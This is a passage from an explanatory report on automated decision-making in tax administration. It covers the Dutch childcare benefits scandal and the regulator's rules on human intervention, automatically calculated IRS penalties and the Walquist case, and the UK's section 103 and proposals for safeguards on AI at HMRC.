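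FSV and the benefits scandal were separate but overlapping problems, though they are often described as one. *Human connection in the digital tax world* (Van de Vijver, 2023), for example, lists the loss of childcare benefit among the consequences of FSV. An FSV entry could make an official more suspicious of a parent. But many people were in FSV because of their tax returns and had nothing to do with childcare benefit, and a parent could lose the benefit without being listed.

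### How a missing receipt led to full repayment

Idrissi's debt came from the way the administration read the law, not from a high score or an entry in FSV. The administration held that parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost of childcare, including their own share, were entitled to none of the benefit. Because Idrissi had no receipt for €300, she would have to repay the whole €11,000, or €33,000 if this happened three years in a row. If her benefit had been proportional to the €11,700 she could account for, she would owe €275 a year.

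The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the strict reading for years. In October 2019 it reversed its case law. It held that parents could keep a benefit in proportion to the costs they had paid, and that the administration could demand less than the full amount if repayment would be disproportionate.

Officials also made choices that no court had required. When they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped payments to all its customers before looking at each family's case. In the best-known investigation, CAF 11, they stopped payments to about 300 families in 2014. They also refused payment plans to parents they classed as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Parents who might have managed €100 a month then had to repay the full sum at once, and many got into further debt, lost their homes or saw their relationships break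 down.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the treatment of these parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It held officials, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts responsible. Parliament had passed a law with too little room for individual circumstances, and the courts had upheld it. A second committee of the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2023), questioned witnesses under oath about government policy on fraud. In its final report in February 2024, it reached a similar conclusion and warned that the same thing could happen again.

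The model can explain only part of the harm, because the compensation scheme covers benefits as far back as 2005, eight years before the model started. Toeslagen used the nationality indicator to score applications for less than three years. The regulator's finding of discrimination holds for that period, but the indicator cannot account for the whole scandal.

### Whether a human in the loop would have prevented the harm

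Toeslagen had human reviewers, but they lacked some of the authority, information, time and willingness they needed to protect people. The common lesson from the scandal, that a person should have been in the loop, is therefore incomplete. Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne (2025) argue more precisely in *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration* that a model's predictions are only probabilities and should not count as decisions. Toeslagen formally followed that principle too, because it never used a score to settle whether a family qualified.

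Officials' lack of authority mattered most to parents like Idrissi, whose papers had a small gap. An official could reject the model's suspicion and approve a complete application. But once €300 was missing, the official could not, under the accepted reading of the law, ask for €275 instead of €11,000. Article 22 of the GDPR would not have solved this, because it does not give officials discretion they otherwise lack.

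Better information would have helped other families more. If officials had known that a score reflected an unusual number of childcare hours, they could have checked the hours and closed the case. In the group investigations, they had evidence about an agency but often none about individual parents. They could have asked each parent for an explanation before stopping payments.

Toeslagen held back payments until officials had finished the check, whereas in New South Wales banks handed over money before an official had looked at anyone's circumstances. This gave the Dutch officials time, but the delay harmed families. For every month that Idrissi waited, she had to find €1,000 for the childminder on a cleaner's wage or do without childcare and perhaps lose her job. Human review of this kind protects people only if it has a short deadline or payments continue in the meantime.

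There is good evidence that senior staff were unwilling to act. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the administration, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in CAF 11 and should compensate the parents. She knew the facts and had the expertise to judge them, but she could not order the payments, and the managers who could did not follow her advice. The memo became public only in 2020. Palmen later became the state secretary (junior minister) responsible for compensating the victims.

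Automation bias may have made some reviewers too suspicious of people with high scores, though it can't explain the cases that officials chose themselves. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of political pressure to find fraud, since both would lead an official to assume a parent was guilty.

If Toeslagen had replaced the model with random selection but kept the strict rule, fewer single parents and foreigners would have faced checks, but Idrissi's missing receipt would still have cost her €11,000 if she had been selected. If it had kept the model but applied a proportional rule, the selection would still have been discriminatory, but she would have owed €275. More careful reviewers could have protected parents whose papers were in order, but they could have helped Idrissi only if the law, or the courts' reading of it, had allowed it.

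### The SyRI judgment

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled on a different Dutch risk system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie). It combined data from the tax administration, municipalities, benefit agencies and other bodies to flag possible fraud, and the government used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the government kept the risk model and its indicators secret. This secrecy prevented people from defending themselves against a risk report and the court from checking whether the system discriminated. The court did not decide whether a report was a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The government did not appeal.

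SyRI played no part in the childcare cases. An official still had to investigate the people it picked out, so the judgment protects people at an earlier stage than Article 22 does. Secret risk scoring can violate someone's rights even if a person makes the final decision.

### Compensation and trust

In December 2020, the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the authorities had recognised around 40,000 as victims by 2025. Parents with larger losses can claim more, but many have waited years for a decision. Parliament also ended the all-or-nothing rule and added a hardship clause to the benefits law, so officials now have much of the authority they had lacked. Toeslagen has been separate from the tax administration since 2021, although both still belong to the finance ministry.

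The scandal has also affected how people see the tax administration. In *Beyond the Blue Envelope*, an interview study of 19 Dutch citizens, participants tended to trust customer service staff but distrust the institution. Some were satisfied with how easy it was to deal with their taxes, while others felt that the office treated them as numbers. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish how common these views are, but they suggest that contact with a helpful person may not be enough to restore trust if people believe that person cannot change what the institution does.

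### New rules for selecting taxpayers

In October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the government on when authorities may use automated risk selection without a specific law. It set five conditions, which it restated in its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025). An authority using such selection must investigate and prevent the risk of discrimination beforehand, and regularly check whether discrimination still occurs. The selection may have serious consequences only after meaningful human intervention, and it must not automatically have other serious effects. People must be able to know about the selection.

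This is more permissive than the eKasa ruling in Slovakia, which required a specific legal framework for such analysis. Members of parliament questioned ministers about the advice after the legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt examined it in an article, and state secretaries Van Marum and Struycken (2025) answered for the government. The regulator has asked the tax administration to say whether it needs further legislation, so the matter remains partly open.

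The regulator placed the tax administration under a five-year supervision programme in April 2024, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). As part of the programme, the regulator asked in March 2025 about every tool the administration used to select people or returns. The administration had more than 100, the oldest from the mid-1990s. Its answers describe oversight at a tax authority in unusual detail.

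| Selection tools in use at the Dutch tax administration, 2025 | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Human intervention takes place | More than 75% |
| No human intervention | Almost 15% |
| Selection criteria based on general experience | 40% |
| No record of how staff chose the criteria | Almost 15% |
| Criteria based on statistical analysis | Less than 10% |
| Use of protected characteristics, such as age, sex or nationality | More than 20% |
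| Data protection impact assessment completed | Less than 10% |

Some of these figures are less worrying than they look, because a tool without human intervention may be lawful if its results have no serious effect on anyone, and age can be relevant because some tax rules have an age limit. The figure of more than 75%, however, comes from the administration and does not show whether the intervention was meaningful.

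The regulator was most concerned about the tools' criteria. For over half the tools, the administration had chosen the criteria from general experience or had no record of its reasons. Experience can be sound, but experience from earlier checks also led Toeslagen to include nationality in its model. The administration had tested very few of the tools for bias. Only a small number involved machine learning, so rules that covered machine learning alone would miss most of the tools.

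The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) found more serious failures in another tax model, the Risk Analysis Model (RAM). The administration had used it to distinguish between people by nationality, among other things, without any known justification. Staff could freely export personal data from it, and for years the administration did not report the system to its own privacy officer or the national regulator. The finance ministry replied that discriminatory use of data does not mean that taxpayers suffered as a result. This may be true, because a person on a list may never be audited, but the unsecured exports would make it hard to trace what happened to everyone on those lists.

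### What the regulator expects of a human reviewer

In July 2025, the regulator published general guidance on meaningful human intervention, announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The guidance covers the person who intervenes, the design of the technology, the work process and how the organisation manages it, so the reviewer's attentiveness is only one of the things that matter.

This soon led to a disagreement over definitions. In December 2025, the tax administration sent the regulator a plan to test all its selection tools. The plan relied heavily on whether an official could judge if a given selection was correct. In *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, an annex to its assessment of the plan, the regulator explained why it considered this too narrow. Besides having the authority and data that the EU guidelines on Article 22 already require,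 the regulator expects an official to understand at least roughly how the tool reached its result and how human judgement affects the final decision, and to be able to consider individual circumstances.

The difference would have mattered to Idrissi. A receipt really was missing, so an official could have found that the model was right to select her, and under the administration's definition that intervention might have counted as meaningful. Under the regulator's definition, it would also matter whether the official could do anything about the €11,000.

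In its February assessment, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), the regulator nevertheless called the plan a solid basis for improvement, but warned that delays could lead to tougher enforcement. The administration aims to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and to correct any defects after that. In the meantime, it can keep using tools whose criteria it has not justified.

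## United States: penalties a computer may impose without a supervisor's approval

In the United States, an official who wants to penalise a taxpayer generally needs a supervisor's written approval. Penalties that a computer calculates automatically are exempt, so software can charge someone $1,200 without anybody's consent. The penalty needs a supervisor's approval again only if the taxpayer disputes it in time and an employee of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considers her reply.

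### Why Congress required approval

Congress created the approval rule in 1998, as section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code. The Senate Finance Committee wanted the IRS to impose penalties only where appropriate "and not as a bargaining chip", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal. An auditor might threaten a $1,200 penalty and offer to drop it if the taxpayer accepts a doubtful tax bill of $6,000. The threat is weaker if a supervisor first has to agree that the taxpayer deserves the penalty.

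According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, no supervisor has to approve penalties for filing late, paying late or paying too little estimated tax, or two penalties on charitable deductions. A final, much broader exception covers any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

TaxProf Blog's *Lesson From The Tax Court* (2023) disputes the usual justification, which is that software has no discretion over the individual taxpayer and so cannot abuse it. Software has no reason to bargain, but the committee also wanted penalties to be appropriate, and a correctly calculated penalty may not be. The law excuses people from the usual penalty for understating tax if they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, and a program that compares two figures has no information about either.

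### How the Automated Underreporter programme works

The IRS's Automated Underreporter programme compares tax returns with reports of people's income from employers, banks, clients and others. In the year to September 2025 it closed 987,460 cases, almost twice the number of IRS audits, and added $5.9 billion in assessments, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*. That is about $6,000 per case.

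If the figures differ, the IRS usually sends a CP2000 notice, which proposes a change but is not yet a bill. According to the IRS's *Topic no. 652, Notice of underreported income*, the notice shows the taxpayer's figures, the figures reported by others and who reported them. Karin Holt would see that the €11,000 figure came from the booking website. She would have 30 days to reply with her refund records, or 60 if she lived abroad.

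If she doesn't reply, or the IRS doesn't accept her explanation, it sends a formal notice of deficiency. She then generally has 90 days to take the case to the US Tax Court before paying. If she does nothing, the IRS assesses the tax and any penalty, and can start collecting them.

The programme can add a 20% penalty for a substantial understatement. For individuals, an understatement is generally substantial if the unpaid tax exceeds the greater of $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax. Holt's €600 would be far below that threshold.

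### Walquist v. Commissioner

In 2019, the Tax Court decided that a penalty of this kind could fall under the exception for automatic calculation. The opinion appears in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019). Craig and Maria Walquist had reported $94,114 of income for 2014 but deducted $87,648 of it based on an argument about "lawful money". They had also left out $1,215 in unemployment benefits, and a computer match detected the omission.

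The IRS handled the case with software for audits by post, a different system from the Automated Underreporter. The software calculated $13,832 in unpaid tax and a penalty of $2,766, and sent the couple a letter proposing both. After five weeks with no reply, it issued a notice of deficiency, though no examiner had reviewed the penalty.

Judge Lauber reasoned that the threshold and the 20% rate are mathematical, and that software had applied them without human involvement. Because no person had considered the penalty, it could hardly have been used as a bargaining chip. The approval rule would also make little sense here, because it refers to the supervisor of the "individual" who made the decision. If the computer were that individual, the court would have to decide who supervised it.

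Lauber also argued that if this penalty didn't qualify, it was hard to imagine one that would. This is less convincing, because according to a footnote in the opinion, the court had already applied the exception to a penalty on a tax-exempt organisation for failing to file its annual return. The exception would therefore still have covered some penalties under a narrower reading.

The case was also a poor test of the opposing argument. The Walquists had no lawyer, refused to take part in the proceedings and demanded that the court garnish the Treasury Secretary's wages. The court fined them $12,500 for their frivolous arguments. Procedurally Taxing's *Some Facts About the Walquist Case, Along with Some Nuance* argues that public records may contradict some of the facts in the opinion.

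The software's figures were also wrong. It had calculated the tax on the couple's full income without accounting for the income that remained on their return after the deduction. Once the case reached court, the IRS reduced the tax by $1,612 and the penalty by $322. The couple deserved a penalty, but the software's excessive one would have stood if they had not gone to court.

The Tax Court applied the same reasoning to the Automated Underreporter in 2021, as Tax Notes reported in *Individual Liable for Penalty; Supervisory Approval Not Required* (2021). Anna Walton, a consultant, had omitted $169,425 of income and did not answer the notice proposing a $12,503 penalty. She later argued that she had relied on her accountant, but the court found this unreasonable because she hadn't read the return before he filed it. The IRS conceded about $84,000 in business deductions, so the penalty had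 to be recalculated.

Parker Tax Publishing's *No Supervisory Approval Needed for Assessment of Penalties Under Sec. 6721(e)* (2023) reports that in 2023 the court extended the exception to a penalty for intentionally disregarding the duty to file wage statements. Intention is a state of mind, so this penalty is much harder to see as mere arithmetic. The lack of human thought, which made automated orders to banks unlawful in New South Wales, exempts a penalty from review in the United States.

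### When a reply brings the approval duty back

The Treasury and IRS regulations in *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024) define the exception in detail and apply to penalties assessed from 23 December 2024. A penalty counts as automatically calculated if a computer program generates the notice proposing it. It stops counting as automatic if the taxpayer disputes the penalty or the underlying tax and an employee considers the reply before the IRS issues the notice of deficiency. A supervisor must then approve the penalty in writing.

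Suppose a freelance translator reports $14,000 in tax. The software finds an unreported $20,000 payment from a client, taxes it at 30% and calculates that she should have reported $20,000 in tax. She has understated her tax by $6,000. The threshold is $5,000, because that is more than 10% of the correct tax ($2,000). Her understatement exceeds it, so the software proposes a penalty of 20% of $6,000, or $1,200.

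If the taxpayer doesn't reply, the software issues the notice of deficiency. If she doesn't petition the Tax Court either, she owes $7,200 plus interest, and no supervisor has to approve the penalty.

Suppose Torres replies that she forgot the payment because she was ill. An examiner decides that the illness doesn't excuse the mistake and keeps the penalty. A supervisor must now approve the $1,200 penalty. If the supervisor refuses, or nobody asks for approval, the IRS can't validly assess it, although Torres still owes the $6,000.

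She might instead prove that $5,000 of the payment was not taxable. Her unpaid tax would fall by $1,500, to $4,500. Because that is below the threshold, she would owe no penalty, and her total bill would be $4,500 instead of $7,200. A fairly small correction can save her much more than the tax on the corrected amount.

| What Torres does | What happens to the $1,200 penalty | Does a supervisor have to approve it? |
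|---|---|---|
| Does not reply | It stands | No |
| Asks for more time, then sends nothing | It stands | No |
| Disputes it, but no employee considers her reply | It stands | No |
| Disputes it, and an examiner rejects her explanation | It stands if the IRS obtains approval in time | Yes |
| Proves that she owes only $4,500 in tax | It disappears | There is no penalty to approve |

One commenter on the draft regulations feared that, in the situation in the third row, the IRS could ignore letters and keep its penalties. The IRS replied that its policy already requires full and fair consideration of taxpayers' evidence, and that how it handles letters was outside the scope of the regulations. It also repeated the argument from Walquist that if no employee made a decision, there is no supervisor to approve it. That argument is logical, but it means that a taxpayer loses a legal protection when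 the agency fails to read her letter.

The IRS's current staff manual, *Return Related Penalties* (2026), confirms that a supervisor must approve a penalty once an employee considers a challenge to it. A supervisor must also approve an examiner's decision not to impose a penalty for a substantial understatement, so an examiner who accepts Torres's illness as an excuse needs approval too. This discourages examiners from dropping penalties just to avoid the paperwork, but it also makes excusing a taxpayer take as much effort as penalizing one.

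A supervisor can approve a penalty with any writing that shows agreement, such as an email or a signature on a covering letter, and doesn't have to give reasons. The regulations guarantee that a second person agrees, but not that this person has studied the case. The European guidelines on meaningful human intervention set a considerably higher standard.

Critics also wanted approval to come earlier. The Tax Court had required it before the IRS formally told a taxpayer about the penalty, but three federal appeals courts found no such deadline in the statute. Under the regulations, the supervisor can sign at any time until the IRS mails the notice of deficiency. An examiner could therefore discuss the $1,200 penalty with Torres for months before anyone approved it. The IRS answered that no commenter had given a specific example of bargaining and that no court had found one.

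The exception gives the IRS a practical reason to leave people out of penalty decisions. The IRS can lose a penalty that an examiner handled if the supervisor's signature is missing, but an automatic penalty carries no such risk. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, has asked Congress to narrow the exception by requiring that an employee decide every negligence penalty and a supervisor approve it.

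### Who replies, and whether they reach a person

This is a kind of review by exception, triggered by the taxpayer's reply, so it protects only those who reply. Like the German free-text field, it gives people a way out of automated processing, but it comes later, when they can already see the proposed change.

The IRS mailed 3.8 million CP2000 notices for the 2010 tax year and estimated that 45% of recipients replied, down from an estimated 60% a year earlier, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The Preservation of Fundamental Taxpayer Rights Is Critical*. About 2.1 million notices therefore went unanswered. These figures are old, and some people may not have replied because they agreed with the notice. Others may have moved, misunderstood it or been afraid to open it.

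More recent evidence comes from audits by post, which the IRS also handles with software until the taxpayer replies. In Tax Notes, the National Taxpayer Advocate cited IRS statistics showing that people with incomes below $50,000 failed to respond to proposed changes 45% of the time. Another Tax Notes article warned that Walquist could harm many poor taxpayers. If people with little money are also less likely to reply, the exception denies a supervisor's review to those who can least afford a mistaken penalty. But the response rate doesn't show how many penalties are wrong.

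In a 2015 audit, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) identified Automated Underreporter cases with potentially inaccurate penalty amounts. It also recommended that the IRS address negligence when it first occurs rather than when a taxpayer repeats a mistake. Software can easily detect repetition, but repetition is only a rough sign of carelessness, because someone may repeat an error that nobody has explained to them.

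Replying to the IRS doesn't guarantee a conversation either. The Taxpayer Advocate Service recommended that the IRS assign one examiner to each postal audit once the taxpayer makes contact, and give the taxpayer that examiner's direct phone number. The IRS refused, saying it relies on automation to handle these audits efficiently. It started 515,612 postal audits in the 2021 fiscal year. Assigning one examiner to each would cost more, but a taxpayer who has to explain her case to a new person on every call may give up, and the IRS then saves time but reaches a less accurate result.

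### Notices that correct arithmetic errors

The IRS can correct some mistakes even faster. If a return contains a wrong sum, inconsistent entries or a missing identification number, the agency can bill the taxpayer without first sending a notice of deficiency. The taxpayer has 60 days to ask the IRS to cancel the change. If she does, the IRS must cancel the bill and use the ordinary procedure if it still wants to collect the tax. If she misses the deadline, she loses the right to challenge the change in Tax Court before paying.

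These notices were often too vague for people to work out what they had supposedly done wrong. In late 2025, Congress passed the Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act to change this. Under the act, a notice must identify the error and the line of the return in plain language, show the calculation and prominently display the deadline for disputing it. The IRS must also let people request a cancellation by phone or in person, as well as in writing. The notice requirements apply to notices sent more than a year after the law took effect, so taxpayers should start to see the new versions around the end of 2026.

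The law doesn't require an official to check the correction before the bill goes out. Its main benefit is that people will know what they can dispute and by when. For a real arithmetic mistake, that may be all the protection a taxpayer needs. The lack of a check matters more when the "error" is a mismatch between the return and a government record, because the record may be wrong.

### The 2023 study of race and audits

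In 2023, researchers at Stanford University, the US Treasury and other institutions estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. Most of the disparity came from audits of people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit the IRS pays to low-income workers.

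*Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (Shaikh, 2025) attributes the disparity to bias in the algorithm's training data. The study itself pointed to the IRS's goals in choosing whom to audit. Its simulations showed higher audit rates for Black taxpayers when returns were selected to avoid audits that found nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. Selecting returns for the largest total underpayment did not have this effect.

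Suppose one return has a 90% chance of containing a $500 error in a credit, and another has a 40% chance of understating business tax by $10,000. An agency that wants to minimize fruitless audits will choose the first, although its expected gain is $450, compared with $4,000 for the second. An examiner who checked the first return would probably find a real error and see no reason to object to the selection. Someone has to compare audit rates across groups to find this kind of disparity, because reviewing cases one by one can't reveal it.

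The IRS commissioner told the Senate in May 2023 that the agency's own early findings supported the study's conclusion. That September, the commissioner announced that the agency would change how it selects returns and substantially cut postal audits of the earned income tax credit and some other credits. By 2025, according to Shaikh, the IRS was developing new tools, but critics still wanted stronger safeguards.

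### AI in audit selection and casework

The IRS now uses machine learning to choose which individual returns, large partnerships and refundable credit claims to audit. Shaikh's survey of public sources counted 68 AI-related modernisation projects in 2025, 27 of them for enforcement. In pilot studies, the agency's new models for refundable credits were better than earlier methods at identifying people at risk of errors.

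According to Shaikh, the IRS says that a human examiner reviews every case that AI selects. This could be true without covering taxpayers like the Walquists, because the match that detected their missing benefits only compared figures. The IRS also tells taxpayers that an examiner looks at a mismatch found by the Automated Underreporter before the CP2000 goes out, yet the Tax Court treats the penalty in that notice as imposed without human involvement. Both can be correct if the examiner checks the income and the software adds the penalty, but then the examiner does not decide whether the taxpayer deserves it.

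A reviewer also needs to know why the model chose a return. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the IRS had not documented its models well enough. Shaikh notes that the poor documentation raises concerns about correcting errors, and that experts expect some auditors to hesitate to override an algorithm. The IRS has refused requests to disclose more about its methods, for the same reason that Germany keeps its filter's thresholds secret, but that reason doesn't justify leaving the IRS's own examiners without adequate documentation.

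The IRS is piloting its case-building AI agent while it has far fewer staff. Its workforce fell from about 102,000 to 74,000 during 2025, according to IRS Solutions, a software company that cites the National Taxpayer Advocate's annual report. Revenue from audits fell by 35% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*, which cites TIGTA's figures. The staff cuts may have contributed, but audits often take years, and enforcement revenue had been at a record high the year before.

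The IRS can send as many notices as before with a smaller workforce because software sends them, but it still needs staff to consider the replies. If 45% of the Automated Underreporter's 987,460 cases brought a reply, and each took an hour to consider, the work would occupy about 270 full-time employees. Even if the real number were several times higher, it would be a small part of a workforce of 74,000. The IRS could read every reply if it had enough trained examiners in the right offices.

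## United Kingdom: giving computers the powers of a tax officer

UK tax law gives many powers to "an officer" of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. In 2020, Parliament declared that HMRC could also use these powers by computer, and that this had always been so. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 makes an automated notice or penalty as valid as one from an officer, but adds no safeguards for taxpayers. It is still unsettled whether a computer may also make decisions that require judgement.

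### The dispute behind section 103

HMRC's computers send people notices to file a tax return, and penalties to those who file late. Under the Taxes Management Act 1970, "an officer of the Board" gives the notice to file. Some taxpayers argued that no officer had given them one, so they had no duty to file and owed no penalty.

The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of tax law, ruled in Rogers and Shaw (2019) that an officer didn't have to sign or send the notice. But if the taxpayer disputed that an officer had authorised it, HMRC had to prove that one had.

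The Court of Appeal's *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) shows how hard that could be. Marano did not file his 2012–13 return on time, and in 2017 HMRC assessed him for £5.7 million in tax and £574,422 in late-filing penalties. He agreed that he had received the notice to file, but HMRC's evidence was a microfiche record and some computer entries, and no witness explained what any officer had done. The first tribunal inferred that officers must have programmed the computers, because the alternatives were hackers or an artificial intelligence that set its own parameters. The Upper Tribunal called this speculation. It wasn't safe to assume that the computers belonged to HMRC, since evidence in Rogers and Shaw had shown that HMRC outsourced some of this work.

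Marano would have won under the old law, but Parliament passed section 103 after the first tribunal's decision and made it retrospective. In July 2024, the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal. HMRC now only has to prove that a notice came from HMRC.

TheyWorkForYou's *HMRC* (2020) records the minister responsible, Jesse Norman, telling MPs that the change protected over £100 billion in tax already collected. HMRC's *Income Tax automation challenges* (2020) forecast no effect on revenue. Both statements can be true, because the section brought in no new money but stopped people from challenging old bills. The section spares only taxpayers who had won on this point before 11 March 2020. Marano lost a technical defence rather than a real protection, since he knew he had to file. A retrospective law would be harder to justify if an officer's involvement could have changed the result.

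### Which notices and penalties the section covers

HMRC's technical note on the plan, *Automated Decisions* (2019), proposed to cover a fixed list of functions. The final text is much broader, covering "anything capable of being done by an officer" under tax law. Its six examples include corrections to returns, tax assessments, penalty decisions, and notices to file for individuals, trustees, partnerships and companies.

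Software can easily apply the late-filing penalties at issue in Marano. Suppose Karin Holt lives in the UK and files her return seven months late, showing £4,000 of tax. She owes £100 at once. After three months, HMRC can charge £10 a day for up to 90 days, which adds £900. After six months, she owes a further 5% of the tax or £300, whichever is higher. Since 5% of £4,000 is £200, she owes £300, and her penalties total £1,300.

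Someone at HMRC has to decide whether to charge the daily penalties, but one decision can cover everyone. Holt can appeal if she had a reasonable excuse, such as a serious illness. The software has no information about the illness, so a person learns of it only after the penalty has arrived.

### Whether a computer may use discretion

Other powers depend on what an officer thinks. Under section 100 of the 1970 Act, an officer sets certain penalties at the amount that "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate". Section 103 lists these decisions among those HMRC may make by computer. Read literally, section 103 gives the computer's figure the same force as an officer's opinion. In Australia, by contrast, Pintarich could not rely on an automated letter because no official had reached the conclusion stated in it.

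Daly reads the section broadly and says it would let a computer open an audit into someone's affairs up to 20 years back. The law firm Travers Smith went further in *Section 103* (2020), writing that Parliament had legislated for HMRC to use artificial intelligence.

The Court of Appeal later contradicted that view. Lady Justice Asplin wrote that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence", and both sides accepted that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves. The court expressly left open whether the section allows a process with no human involvement. The court did not need Asplin's remark about AI to decide the case, which concerned notices from 2013, so a later court might not follow it. But the remark gives taxpayers a strong argument against any penalty set by a machine-learning model.

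Rule-based software raises a different problem, because general administrative law requires an authority with discretion to remain willing to consider exceptions. HMRC could write a rule that halves a penalty whenever someone admits a mistake within 30 days. Officials would then have used their judgement in advance for everyone, but a fixed rule cannot allow for cases they did not foresee.

In 2020, Scottish National Party MP Alison Thewliss asked what would protect businesses if a computer took over discretionary decisions, and whether they could still reach a person with the power to help. Norman replied that nothing was changing and that the law should leave as little as possible to personal discretion. According to TheyWorkForYou, he also distinguished between carrying out a decision automatically and being able to make one, and said he had commissioned work on safeguards. The committee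 then approved the clause unchanged.

### The case for new safeguards

The most detailed proposal for reform comes from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute in London. In September 2024, its Tax Law Review Committee published *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, a discussion paper by the solicitor Kunal Nathwani. Nathwani (2024) supports the use of AI at HMRC but argues that Parliament should first authorise it and give taxpayers rights they can enforce in court.

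Nathwani's argument starts from tax law's assumption that an officer makes the decision by weighing the facts and can later give reasons. Rule-based software doesn't change this much, because people can explain its rules. But if a machine-learning model is a "black box", whose workings people can't follow, an officer who approves its result doesn't know why the model produced it. The officer can suggest a plausible reason from the file, but this is a guess about how the model reached its result.

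Suppose a model proposes a £900 penalty for Holt. The officer sees that she reported her mistake late and tells her this is why the penalty is so high, but the model may have given more weight to her postcode or her type of work. If so, Holt would spend her appeal explaining a delay that had little effect on the penalty. Add-on tools can estimate which facts mattered most, but Nathwani notes that they give only approximations.

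Officers who check the model's decisions quickly may approve nearly everything because of automation bias. But if they reconsider every case thoroughly, HMRC pays for the same work twice and loses the consistency that made the model attractive. However, an officer who decides afresh can give real reasons for the decision, having made it themselves. That may be worth the extra cost for a large penalty, though not for a £100 one.

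Human officers can also be biased or give reasons that aren't their real ones. Nathwani answers that one officer handles a limited number of cases, while a model can repeat the same error across the whole country. The paper's main examples support this point about scale better than the case for special rules for AI. Robodebt used a simple formula, and in the Dutch scandal much of the harm came from officials' strict reading of the law. Nathwani accepts that the proposed safeguards would suit rule-based systems too.

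| Stage | What Nathwani proposes |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | Parliament expressly permits AI decisions and lists prohibited uses. HMRC must consider data protection, equality and human rights law |
| Risk scores | The law specifies how HMRC determines risk levels, with some details kept secret if necessary |
| Training data | HMRC uses large, varied and reliable data, follows a published standard against bias, and retrains models at set intervals |
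| Introduction | HMRC tests each model before use, and officers then decide a share of live cases independently |
| Later use | HMRC audits models every year, including their effect on under-represented groups |
| Errors passed on | Other departments correct decisions that relied on HMRC's mistakes |
| Individual decisions | HMRC tells taxpayers when it has used AI and explains the actual reasons for the result |
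| Public information | HMRC describes its models, training methods and data |

These duties could go into a tax-specific AI law or a new HMRC AI Charter backed by legislation. HMRC already has a charter, but the law says only that HMRC "will aspire" to its standards, so taxpayers can't enforce them in the tax tribunals. To meet the duty to give actual reasons, HMRC would at first have to use simpler models that people can follow, even if a black-box model predicted better.

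The testing proposal is the most practical. In the first period, officers might decide half of the cases from the same information as the model, without seeing its answer. If the model makes 1,000 penalty decisions and officers disagree with it in 40 of the 500 they also decide, the disagreement rate is 8%. If HMRC had published a limit of 5%, its commissioners, who run the authority, would have to retrain the model, stop using it or decide to continue anyway. If the model stayed within the limit, officers would check perhaps a quarter of cases in a second period.

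This avoids automation bias during the test, but it measures only whether the model agrees with officers. If both give too little weight to illness as an excuse, the test will not reveal the problem. Another weakness is that the commissioners could keep using a model that has failed, although HMRC would have to publish the results and the commissioners' decision.

### How AI could help taxpayers

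Daly agrees that AI can threaten the rule of law, but argues that it can also bring tax administration closer to it. The rule of law requires officials to apply the law as written, give reasons and settle matters within a reasonable time, and human officials often fall short of this. An official may hide the real reason for an audit or be unaware of it. Courts deal with this by examining evidence afterwards, and Daly thinks they could treat explanations of AI decisions the same way.

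This weakens Nathwani's contrast between officers who know their reasons and models whose reasons people have to guess. But someone can cross-examine an officer, who may admit to having ignored a document. A model's explanation is useful only if HMRC keeps the data and the version of the model behind the decision, so that an expert can change one fact and see whether the result changes. Daly also reports broad agreement among scholars that opaque models should not directly determine people's rights, so the disagreement with Nathwani is narrower than it first appears.

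Daly also cites a Spanish chatbot that answers questions about VAT, which cut email traffic by 90%. Such tools help people follow the law, as long as they can rely on the answers. Daly suggests that a statute could bind the tax authority to its chatbot's answers, and Nathwani wants the government to settle this question before HMRC offers taxpayers a chatbot. Without such a rule, someone could follow HMRC's advice and still face a penalty.

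Faster analysis could also justify shorter time limits for audits. HMRC generally has four years to reopen a taxpayer's affairs, six if the taxpayer was careless and 20 in cases of fraud. HMRC has used Connect, its data-matching and risk system, since 2010, but Parliament has kept these limits, so the greater speed has so far benefited HMRC more than the people it investigates.

Connect may also help HMRC apply the law more evenly by finding unpaid tax. Daly notes that the tax gap, the difference between tax due and tax paid, fell from 7.5% in 2005–06 to 4.7% in 2018–19. This is weak evidence for Connect, because the period began five years before Connect did and other enforcement also changed. Daly also criticises section 103 for permitting serious decisions without explicit safeguards. German law provides such safeguards for its automated systems.

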